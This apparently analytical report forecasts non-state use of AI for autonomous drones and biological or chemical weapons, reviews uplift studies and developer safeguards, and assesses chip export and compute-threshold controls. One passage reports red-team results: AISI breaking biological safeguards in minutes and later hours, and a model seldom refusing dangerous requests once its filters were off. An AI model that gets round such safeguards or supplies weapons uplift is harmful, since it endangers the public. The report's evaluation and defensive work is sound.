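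Hezbollah shows how much the organizational obstacle still matters. It has flown drones for more than 20 years, yet in mid-2026 it reportedly had only about 90 FPV operators in southern Lebanon, and it struggled to coordinate them with its ground troops. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that decades of reliance on rockets and missiles probably discouraged senior commanders from investing in small drones, as adoption-capacity theory would predict. A shortage of trainees can't be the main reason for the low number of operators, because a Ukrainian pilot needs only three to five weeks of training.

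Hezbollah changed its approach after its defeat in 2024 and the loss of its smuggling route through Syria. It had flown FPV drones by June 2024 but didn't use them heavily until March 2026, about 21 months later.

Gilli and Gilli were therefore wrong about cheap short-range drones, which were not their main subject, but they are still largely right about long-range strikes and coordinated campaigns. AI reduces some organizational demands and adds others. Terminal guidance makes a drone easier to fly, so a group can use less skilled pilots. Self-targeting removes the pilot but requires someone who can train the vision software, fit it to the aircraft and diagnose targeting errors. A swarm requires the same expertise and considerably more engineering.

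### Why open-weight language models are the wrong starting point

The date when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one has little to do with drones, though forecasts for hacking start from it. A drone has to recognize objects in a camera image many times a second, on a computer light enough to carry. Small vision models can do this, and the V2U runs its software on a single commercial computing module from Nvidia. The largest language models need a rack of data-center chips, so a drone that relied on one would need a connection that an enemy could jam.

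Such vision models have been freely available for years. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, warned that open-source AI and light onboard computers already made it possible to turn civilian drones into autonomous weapons. Non-state groups have therefore had access to software for terminal guidance and basic self-targeting for at least four years. No use by these groups has been confirmed, so something other than access to the software must be causing the delay.

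In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that terrorists can use simpler models than armies need. An army loses expensive equipment and public support when its weapons hit the wrong target, but many terrorist groups attack civilians and accept imprecise weapons. Software that would fail against camouflage on the Ukrainian front might work well enough in an undefended city. Fishman expects such attacks within the next few years. He discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, but his point about precision is sound, and it means a terrorist group could skip much of the data collection and testing that makes self-targeting hard for armies.

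Language models can shorten the adoption delay by helping people write and fix software. Former ISWAP members credited chatbots with solving problems that had held up their armed drones. But a chatbot can't supply parts or carry out test flights.

A better starting point is the date when a state begins to use a capability routinely in war, because other groups can then see that it works. Companies also start to make the parts in quantity, and trained people and captured examples begin to circulate. A forecaster can then add the adoption delay to that date.

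### When each level is likely to arrive

Terminal guidance was in wide use in Ukraine by late 2024. The Islamic State took two years to go from its first drone purchases to a deadly attack, and the Tamil Tigers took about four years to copy suicide bombing. Adding two to four years to late 2024 puts the first non-state use of terminal guidance between late 2026 and late 2028. For self-targeting, adding the same delay to mid-2025, when Russia was launching V2U drones daily, gives mid-2027 to mid-2029. The table extends that range to the end of 2030 because self-targeting requires more data and testing.

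A forecast for swarms has no clear starting date because states don't yet use them routinely. If states start using them routinely in 2027 or 2028, a group with strong outside support might follow in the early 2030s.

| Level | First confirmed use by a non-state group | Routine use by a well-supported group |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted | Already happened | Already happened |
| Terminal guidance | Between now and the end of 2028 | 2028 to 2030 |
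| Self-targeting | Mid-2027 to the end of 2030 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Swarm | 2030 to 2036 | After 2032, if at all |

Each of these ranges is a judgment with perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right. A lone attacker with software skills could be the first to use a self-targeting drone, because that would take only one crude attack. Routine use will require an organization.

How much jamming groups will face is a major unknown, and jamming is their main reason to want AI guidance. When Russia launched 188 drones at Ukraine on November 26, 2024, Ukraine sent 95 of them off course by feeding them false satellite coordinates. This would not work on a drone that steers by camera. Against an army with little jamming equipment, however, piloted drones work well enough that a group gains little from AI guidance.

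Fiber-optic cable could also delay the adoption of AI guidance, because it solves the same problem more simply. Israel is testing systems to intercept fiber-optic drones, and if those systems work, Hezbollah will have more reason to try AI. Some defenses should work against any small drone, however it is guided. In an August 2025 demonstration in Indiana, a microwave weapon disabled 49 drones with a single pulse.

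The supply of parts is hard to control. Conflict Armament Research took apart four Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine and documented 495 components, 82 percent of them made by American companies. If Iran can get such parts in bulk despite sanctions, a militia can probably find the few it needs. Small groups could have terminal guidance within months of somebody selling a cheap, ready-made guidance unit that a hobbyist could install, because they would no longer need their own engineers.

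Help from state sponsors could change the forecast dates more than any other factor. Iran gave the Houthis designs, training and technical help, and US intelligence estimated in 2024 that their longest-range drone could fly 2,500 kilometers. No non-state group has come close to that range on its own. Late in 2024, Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that then overthrew Syria's government. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

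Groups that receive drones can also pass them on. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis sent weapons, including drones, to al-Shabaab in early 2026. Russia and Ukraine both have drones that choose their own targets, and both have reasons to arm the other's enemies. A sponsor may hold back its best models for fear that an enemy will capture or trace them. But if a sponsor hands over finished self-targeting drones, a group could use them after a few weeks of training, years before it could build its own.

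## Forecasting AI help with biological and chemical weapons

Armed groups have seldom used biological or chemical weapons, so forecasters have far fewer past cases to count than they do for drones. The group best known for trying, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, got poor results, even though it spent heavily on both kinds of weapon in the early 1990s and recruited university-trained scientists to make them. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread such weapons, the cult's biological program failed because its members couldn't tell dangerous material from harmless. The nerve agent the cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, though it was impure and much weaker than it could have been.

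The essay blames the cult's poor understanding of its weapons and concludes that technical help would have made them "many orders of magnitude more lethal". The case can't support such a strong claim. Some of the cult's mistakes were factual errors that an expert could have corrected in a sentence and a chatbot might correct today. Others may have come from a lack of practical skill, or tacit knowledge. Nobody can rerun the program to find out how much each kind of mistake contributed.

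Aum met the requirements for an adopter under adoption-capacity theory because it was rich and new, and had no older way of fighting to defend. But its scientists worked in secret for a leader whom few members dared to disappoint, so they got little outside criticism and had good reason to hide bad results. A chatbot could have provided some of that criticism, but the scientists would still have had to admit their failures to the leader.

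### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet:

**uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI**

A result of 1 means the model made no difference. The result depends heavily on whether success is defined as a correct answer to a written question, a sound written plan, or finished work in a laboratory.

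Question tests are the cheapest to run. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Experts, mostly with PhDs, averaged 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by October 2025 the best model scored roughly 61 percent in biology, about 1.6 times the experts' average. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the best models scored almost 1.9 times as high as the experts.

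Such scores measure how well a model answers questions, but a novice may not know what to ask it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of written biology tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using the internet had scores on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so novices could gain more by learning to use the models well.

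### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, participants play attackers and write a plan, which experts grade. The best-known early example is RAND's red-team study, published in 2024. It gave some of its 15 teams only the internet and the others a language model as well, and it found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. The models dated from summer 2023, and a study with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect.

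Amazon ran a much larger exercise on one of its models before release (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The 527 participants had little or no relevant training; 139 worked on a biological scenario and 137 on a chemical one. In both, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and others planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. The graders didn't know which plans involved AI.

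The study counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved some part of the plans, by at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing plans from scratch and for people revising them. The model's help with biological and chemical weapons plans did not meet this standard, but its help with radiological weapons plans did. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a retest.

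A model can fail such a strict test and still help somewhat. In the chemical scenario, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, such as avoiding the police, but not the science. The graders rated its instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical cases and 19 percent of the biological ones. They still gave the AI-assisted plans a low average chance of causing mass casualties, about 11 percent for chemical plans and 3 percent for biological ones. Nobody carried out the plans, so these figures are expert guesses.

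AISI found a larger effect on a narrower task. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible one. The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the AI group's success rate would be 54 percent, or 2.7 times as high.

In the newest planning trial, Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to plan a biological attack with either Moonshot's Kimi K3 or its own Beam model, which it had not yet released. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The trial was too small to show which model helps more, and it had no internet-only group, so it can't show whether either model helps at all. It does suggest that novices still find it difficult to produce a complete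 plan in five hours with a current open-weight model.

### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of hands-on work, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They set five tasks that together model the work of making a virus, but gave no instructions beyond safety training and a lesson in using AI. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with some safeguards switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

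Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no effect. People with AI also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

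Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They looked at a task that began with a choice people could make at a computer, before any hands-on work. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination that could work. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

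The models had often given wrong advice about that choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore show more uplift. But the 29 people who chose correctly may have been the most capable in the group, so better advice might not bring the others up to 41 percent.

| Study and task | What it measured | AI group compared with internet group | 95 percent range |
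|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written biology tasks | Accuracy | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| AISI, written protocols | Odds of a feasible protocol | 4.7 times | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | Success rate, pooled estimate | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, all core laboratory tasks | Share who finished | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such figures directly because the studies measure different things. Still, the table is good reason not to predict laboratory success from a high score on written work.

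AISI reports better results for novices in its internal studies. With AI, they succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated novices may have both used the model more and succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the one task they checked.

### Where developers place their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. CB-1 matters more for most non-state actors, because few could invent a weapon even with a model's help.

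Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, treats the model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, because the company finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model crosses that threshold. It rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible" and gives no yearly probability.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. The biology experts who tested it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved them time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third scored it zero. The model made errors that people without expertise tended to carry forward, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. A novice working alone would struggle to notice such errors.

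Anthropic made the same two judgments about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). In November it again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind.

OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes High capability, which could help novices make known threats, from Critical capability, which could help experts create new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for each. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology but saw no distinct improvement over earlier models. AISI publishes measurements rather than a rating. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in October that AI could change the biological threat,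 according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

These judgments led to tighter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The filters also caught harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent but kept those on virology and toxicology. Biomedical organizations can now apply for a less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also limits its specialized life-science model to users it trusts.

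Biological safeguards have improved more than most other AI safeguards. AISI got around one leading model's biological safeguards in ten minutes. Getting around those of a model released six months later took an expert more than seven hours, though AISI has eventually succeeded against every system it has tested. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra seldom refused one type of dangerous request when OpenAI switched off its outer filters. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused such requests every time.

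Vetting users creates a problem because the people with the best reasons for access are also the most able to misuse it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a report Anthropic published in September on five cases of worrying biological research, which the company had blocked. The users were scientists, so trials with novices can't show how much AI would help people like them.

### Biological design tools

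Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences or molecular structures instead of ordinary text. They produce candidates, such as sequences or molecules, that the user has to evaluate, whereas a chatbot can explain a procedure to someone who doesn't understand it.

In the best-known recent example, researchers at the Arc Institute in California used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Igiogbe (2026) explains in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* that the researchers still had to pick the most promising designs, build them and test them in a laboratory. eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the designs were less original than they seemed, because the model was trained on many close relatives of a well-known virus and then prompted with the start of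 that virus's genome.

In chemistry, a drug-discovery model once listed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. These were candidates, and someone would still have to make one and show that it worked.

| | Chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to train | Hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier | Often far less; AlphaFold took about a millionth of the computation |
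| Access | Safeguarded service, or open weights months later | Often a free download from a research group |
| Skill needed | Ability to ask questions and notice wrong answers | Training in biology or chemistry, some programming, and a laboratory to test results |
| Most useful to | People who lack knowledge | Experts who want something new |

Design tools are therefore cheap and easy to obtain but take a lot of skill to use. A small armed group would gain little from them because even known weapons are beyond its abilities. A state program or a rogue specialist could gain more. Users would need less skill if a general-purpose model could run the design software for them. AISI found in 2025 that AI agents could do parts of this work but struggled to complete a design from start to finish. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that judgment was still a weakness a year later.

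### Is expertise or practice the barrier?

The case that AI can supply what attackers lack is strongest for knowledge. Models now answer questions better than many experts, are available at any hour, and can look at a photograph of a failed experiment. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, and a whole procedure within weeks or months. Thousands of high-school and university students do laboratory work every year. They estimate that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require that skill.

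However, about 94 percent of the students in the 2025 trial failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI. They had a good laboratory, free materials and no need to hide. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials in secret, then produce a weapon and deliver it. Aum had far more money and time than the students and still failed with biological weapons.

Jia and colleagues call these skills easy, but students usually learn them from a teacher who corrects their mistakes, and a clandestine cell may not have one. The trial was also limited, because it gave people only 156 hours, while a determined person could practice for a year. Its novices also used models that made mistakes newer ones avoid.

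The evidence so far supports the practice argument for complete beginners using 2025 models. There is much less evidence about people with some training, such as a biology graduate who has worked in a different field, because Amazon's study deliberately excluded them and the 2025 trial included few. These people already have many of the practical skills, so an AI model that fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields could help them more than it helps beginners or leading experts.

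Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would do most to settle the argument, especially with a second group who have some laboratory training. If the AI group finished several times as often as the internet group, lack of expertise would have been the main barrier to the laboratory work. If the models gave correct advice and people still failed as often as the internet group, the barrier would be lack of practice. The researchers would have to check the advice as well as the results, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

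The new trial would also have to be large enough to detect an effect. If 6.6 percent of the internet group again finished, researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold increase in the completion rate. To detect a 1.4-fold increase, they would need about 1,600 in each. A trial the size of the last one could therefore detect a large increase but would probably miss a modest one. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

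No ethical study could test how hard it is to obtain materials secretly or to carry out an attack. If a trial found that AI greatly helps people with laboratory work, it would show that one barrier had been removed, but these two would remain.

### Cost, access and organization

Cost will rarely delay an attempt. Almost anyone can afford to run an open-weight model, and Aum had plenty of money. But the cost of a suitable laboratory could stop a lone individual who doesn't already have access to one.

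Non-state actors now mostly have access to models as capable as those in the 2025 trial. If biology follows the general access lag of three to ten months, open-weight models matched the trial's models by mid-2026 at the latest. With the same lag, open-weight models would match November 2026's best models between February and September 2027. Until then, the stronger safeguards on biology should give some protection against anyone without the skill or patience to defeat them.

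Organization is the main uncertainty, and it varies by type of actor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that lone actors will gain information but still struggle with the physical work, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, already have equipment and a legitimate reason to use it, so they are the actors most likely to lack only knowledge. Most armed groups have shown little interest in these weapons. Former Boko Haram members said their group had considered them, but it used AI only for conventional purposes.

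| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI advice at the mid-2025 level without effective safeguards | Probably already available |
| Open-weight models match the best of November 2026 in biology | February to September 2027 |
| A public laboratory trial finds that AI at least triples novices' completion rate | About an even chance by the end of 2028 |
| A non-state actor kills 100 or more people with a biological weapon | A small chance each year, with no useful date |

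The even chance in the third row is a judgment based mainly on the mistakes that newer models no longer make. It could be too high if nobody pays for a large enough trial.

### Why a small yearly chance matters

Planners often compare risks by expected deaths:

**expected deaths per year = chance of an attack that year × deaths if it happens**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent over ten years. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, twice that of 50 ordinary attacks that each kill ten people. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, it would add 400 expected deaths a year, even though the most likely outcome in any year would still be no attack.

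The historical record is too limited to establish whether 0.1 percent is the right order of magnitude. No non-state actor is known to have killed 100 people with a biological weapon in the past 50 years. But even if the yearly chance had been 6 percent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of going 50 years without such an attack. The record is also consistent with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Estimates therefore depend on judgments about how many people would try and how many would fail, and those judgments vary widely.

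For the same reason, an analyst can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough death toll. It helps to ask how much a measure would reduce the chance of those deaths, and what harm it would do. A filter that blocks a dangerous request and inconveniences a few virologists is easy to defend, but one that blocks most of biology could delay treatments that would save lives. The false alarms that led Anthropic to loosen its filters were part of that harm.

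The argument applies mainly to diseases that spread from person to person, because the number of deaths has no obvious ceiling. A chemical weapon harms only the people exposed to it. Aum's experience suggests that a crude chemical attack is easier to carry out than a biological one. Planners should therefore expect chemical attacks to be more frequent and prepare hospitals and emergency services for them, even though biological attacks account for more of the expected deaths.

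## What the forecasts imply for controls on computing power

Advanced AI chips are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make, so governments can count and restrict them much more easily than they can restrict knowledge. The United States has adopted or considered limits on chip exports, reporting rules for models trained with a great deal of computing power, identity checks on customers who rent chips, and tracking of the chips. It designed most of these measures with China in mind. Their effect on armed and criminal groups depends on which route to a model each measure blocks (a provider's service, open weights, stolen weights or training) and how long a group would need to get around it.

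### Export controls and the 2025 diffusion framework

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have sorted countries into tiers and required licenses for chip exports worldwide, with exceptions for buyers that met security conditions.

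It also put export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to those trained with at least 10^26 operations. It might have made theft harder by keeping weights out of poorly protected foreign data centers, but it exempted open-weight models, so non-state actors could still get capabilities from them.

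Companies never had to comply with the framework. Most of its requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that two days before that, BIS announced it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to rule on the legal status of the press release that had announced the change, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

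The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework, including its control on closed weights, when it took effect on November 19, 2026. No standing rule of this kind remains, although the government used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two models by nationality.

The new rule also closes a gap in the chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries when they couldn't buy them. Exporters now need a license if they know that a foreign data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, because BIS thinks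 buyers there are too likely to pass chips on. American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H800 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which scores about 16,000, so about 750 of these chips would reach the threshold. If they ran at 15 to 35 percent of top speed, as Denain and Wu assume, they would take 12 to 28 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

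An armed group that only wants to run a model needs far fewer chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, less than 5 percent of the 750-chip threshold. Hezbollah in Lebanon and al-Shabaab in Somalia are both based in embargoed countries, but neither has any evident reason to rent 750 chips.

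### Whether the controls have slowed open-weight developers

Chip controls reach small groups mainly by slowing the companies, most of them Chinese, whose open-weight models those groups would download. Suppose that controls leave a developer with only 1/k of the computing it would otherwise have. If it changes nothing else, it has to wait until efficiency has improved k-fold before it can train the same model:

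**delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)**

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, halving a developer's computing power would delay it by about 4.6 months. The delay would be 8.4 months with 2.7-fold yearly gains and three months with 16-fold gains. These are upper estimates, because a developer short of chips can cut back on experiments, train on a stronger model's outputs or concentrate on one skill, as Z.ai did with hacking.

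Even so, a delay of that size would be large compared with the access lag, which Epoch AI estimates at about four months. If the controls have halved the computing power available to the best Chinese developers, they could explain the whole lag. They can't have had the full effect of a tenfold cut, because with sixfold gains a year that would cause a delay of more than 15 months, which is longer than any published estimate of the lag.

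The published lags don't show whether the controls have had any effect. Since 2025 the general lag has grown slightly and the lag in hacking has shrunk, and nobody can observe what would have happened with unrestricted exports. Z.ai and MiniMax spend far less on research computing than OpenAI does, but the reason may be a lack of money as much as a lack of chips. Amazon faces no chip controls, yet by Raschka's estimate its open-weight model Ergo was almost twice as far behind the frontier in December 2026 as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have been trying to release its best work, but the comparison suggests that the lag depends on more than access to chips.

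Earlier controls were also leaky, so a small effect from them doesn't prove that tighter controls would fail. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore.

The November rule offers a better test. If it works, Chinese open-weight models should fall further behind the frontier from about the second half of 2027, once developers have used up the computing power they rented before the February deadline. The lag of American open-weight models, which the rule doesn't affect, should stay about the same. If both lags grow, the cause is probably something else, such as a jump at the frontier. For now, a forecaster should add no more than about three months to the lag for the rule, and nothing for a capability that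 developers outside China are also likely to release, because a group needs only one good model. Companies in the United States, South Korea and Abu Dhabi also publish weights.

### Reporting thresholds and their erosion

A reporting threshold does not by itself block any route to non-state actors, but it helps a government identify which developers to watch and may lead to tests before a dangerous model comes out. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the 10^26 figure to determine which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for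 federal legislation.

A fixed threshold covers less every year, because the same ability takes less computing. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one will later take:

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
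| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The November chip rule weakens in the same way. The 750 chips that would need at least 12 years to perform 10^26 operations could perform 2.8 × 10^24 in four to ten months. At sixfold gains, a company just under the rule's limit could therefore start training in late 2028 and reproduce one of today's 10^26-operation models in less than a year.

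In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were below the 10^26 threshold. It had seemed likely that at least frontier models would stay above it as developers spent more. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the view of Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, that a rule based only on 10^26 can miss capable models and that it had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

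The disclosure doesn't cover every model. In a comment on backslashN's post about it, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the first Fable took 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If he is right, the threshold can still cover the most capable models at first, but it won't cover equally capable ones that other developers train a year later. Those later models matter more to criminals because some of them will have open weights.

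Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. At sixfold gains a year, that would postpone the problem by about 15 months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the change would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He says leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure. Judging by Anthropic's numbers, that gap looks too large, at least for its own models. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models.

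Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would miss some important open-weight models. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Yet R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores within five months of that model's release.

Regulators could instead set thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient developer couldn't avoid such a limit by using less computing power. But Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so it could miss a model trained intensively for hacking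 at that stage. For non-state use, direct tests of hacking and biological ability are a better basis for thresholds than computing power or pretraining loss, even though they cost more and can be run only once a model exists.

### Identity checks and chip tracking

Of these controls, only identity checks on cloud customers target the chips a small group would use. In January 2024, BIS proposed making American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were and report those that trained large AI models. The proposal was still not final when the Biden administration ended a year later. The November 2026 rule requires data centers to investigate their customers, but mainly to find out whether a company from China or another embargoed country owns or controls those customers.

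A broader rule would make it harder to rent chips to run downloaded or stolen weights. To affect a criminal business, it would have to cover rentals as small as about eight chips, which is enough to run GLM-5.3, so it would also affect a huge number of ordinary customers. A determined group could use a front company or a cloud provider in a country without such a rule. The two brothers who bought drone parts for the Islamic State used real technology companies in Britain, which would probably have passed a basic check. The checks would still deter some people and leave records for the police.

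Home computers limit how long the checks can delay criminals' access to AI capabilities. Models that fit on a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, while the best open-weight models of any size trail it by 3 to 10 months. So even if criminals could not rent chips anywhere, many capabilities would reach them only a few months later than now. The delay would be longer for attacks that need a very large model and a lot of computing power.

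Chip tracking is meant to stop smuggling. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that chips estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring signal delays from several landmarks, and shut down if they are in the wrong country. Chips could also require regular authorization to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues say that firmware updates could add these features to existing designs, but they don't expect perfect security.

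In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) were less confident about the technology. They saw no technical obstacle to following shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centers, but gave their lowest readiness rating to location tracking by the chips themselves. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The Bureau's summary of its November 2026 rule lists licenses, customer checks and reports, but no location-tracking technology.

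Tracking chip locations could make the limits on Chinese developers harder to evade and so lengthen the lag, but it would do little directly against a militia or gang. A chip in a licensed data center reports the right location whoever is renting it, and tracking that is accurate only to within a hundred kilometers can't distinguish a university from a safe house in the same city.

### The comparison with fissile material

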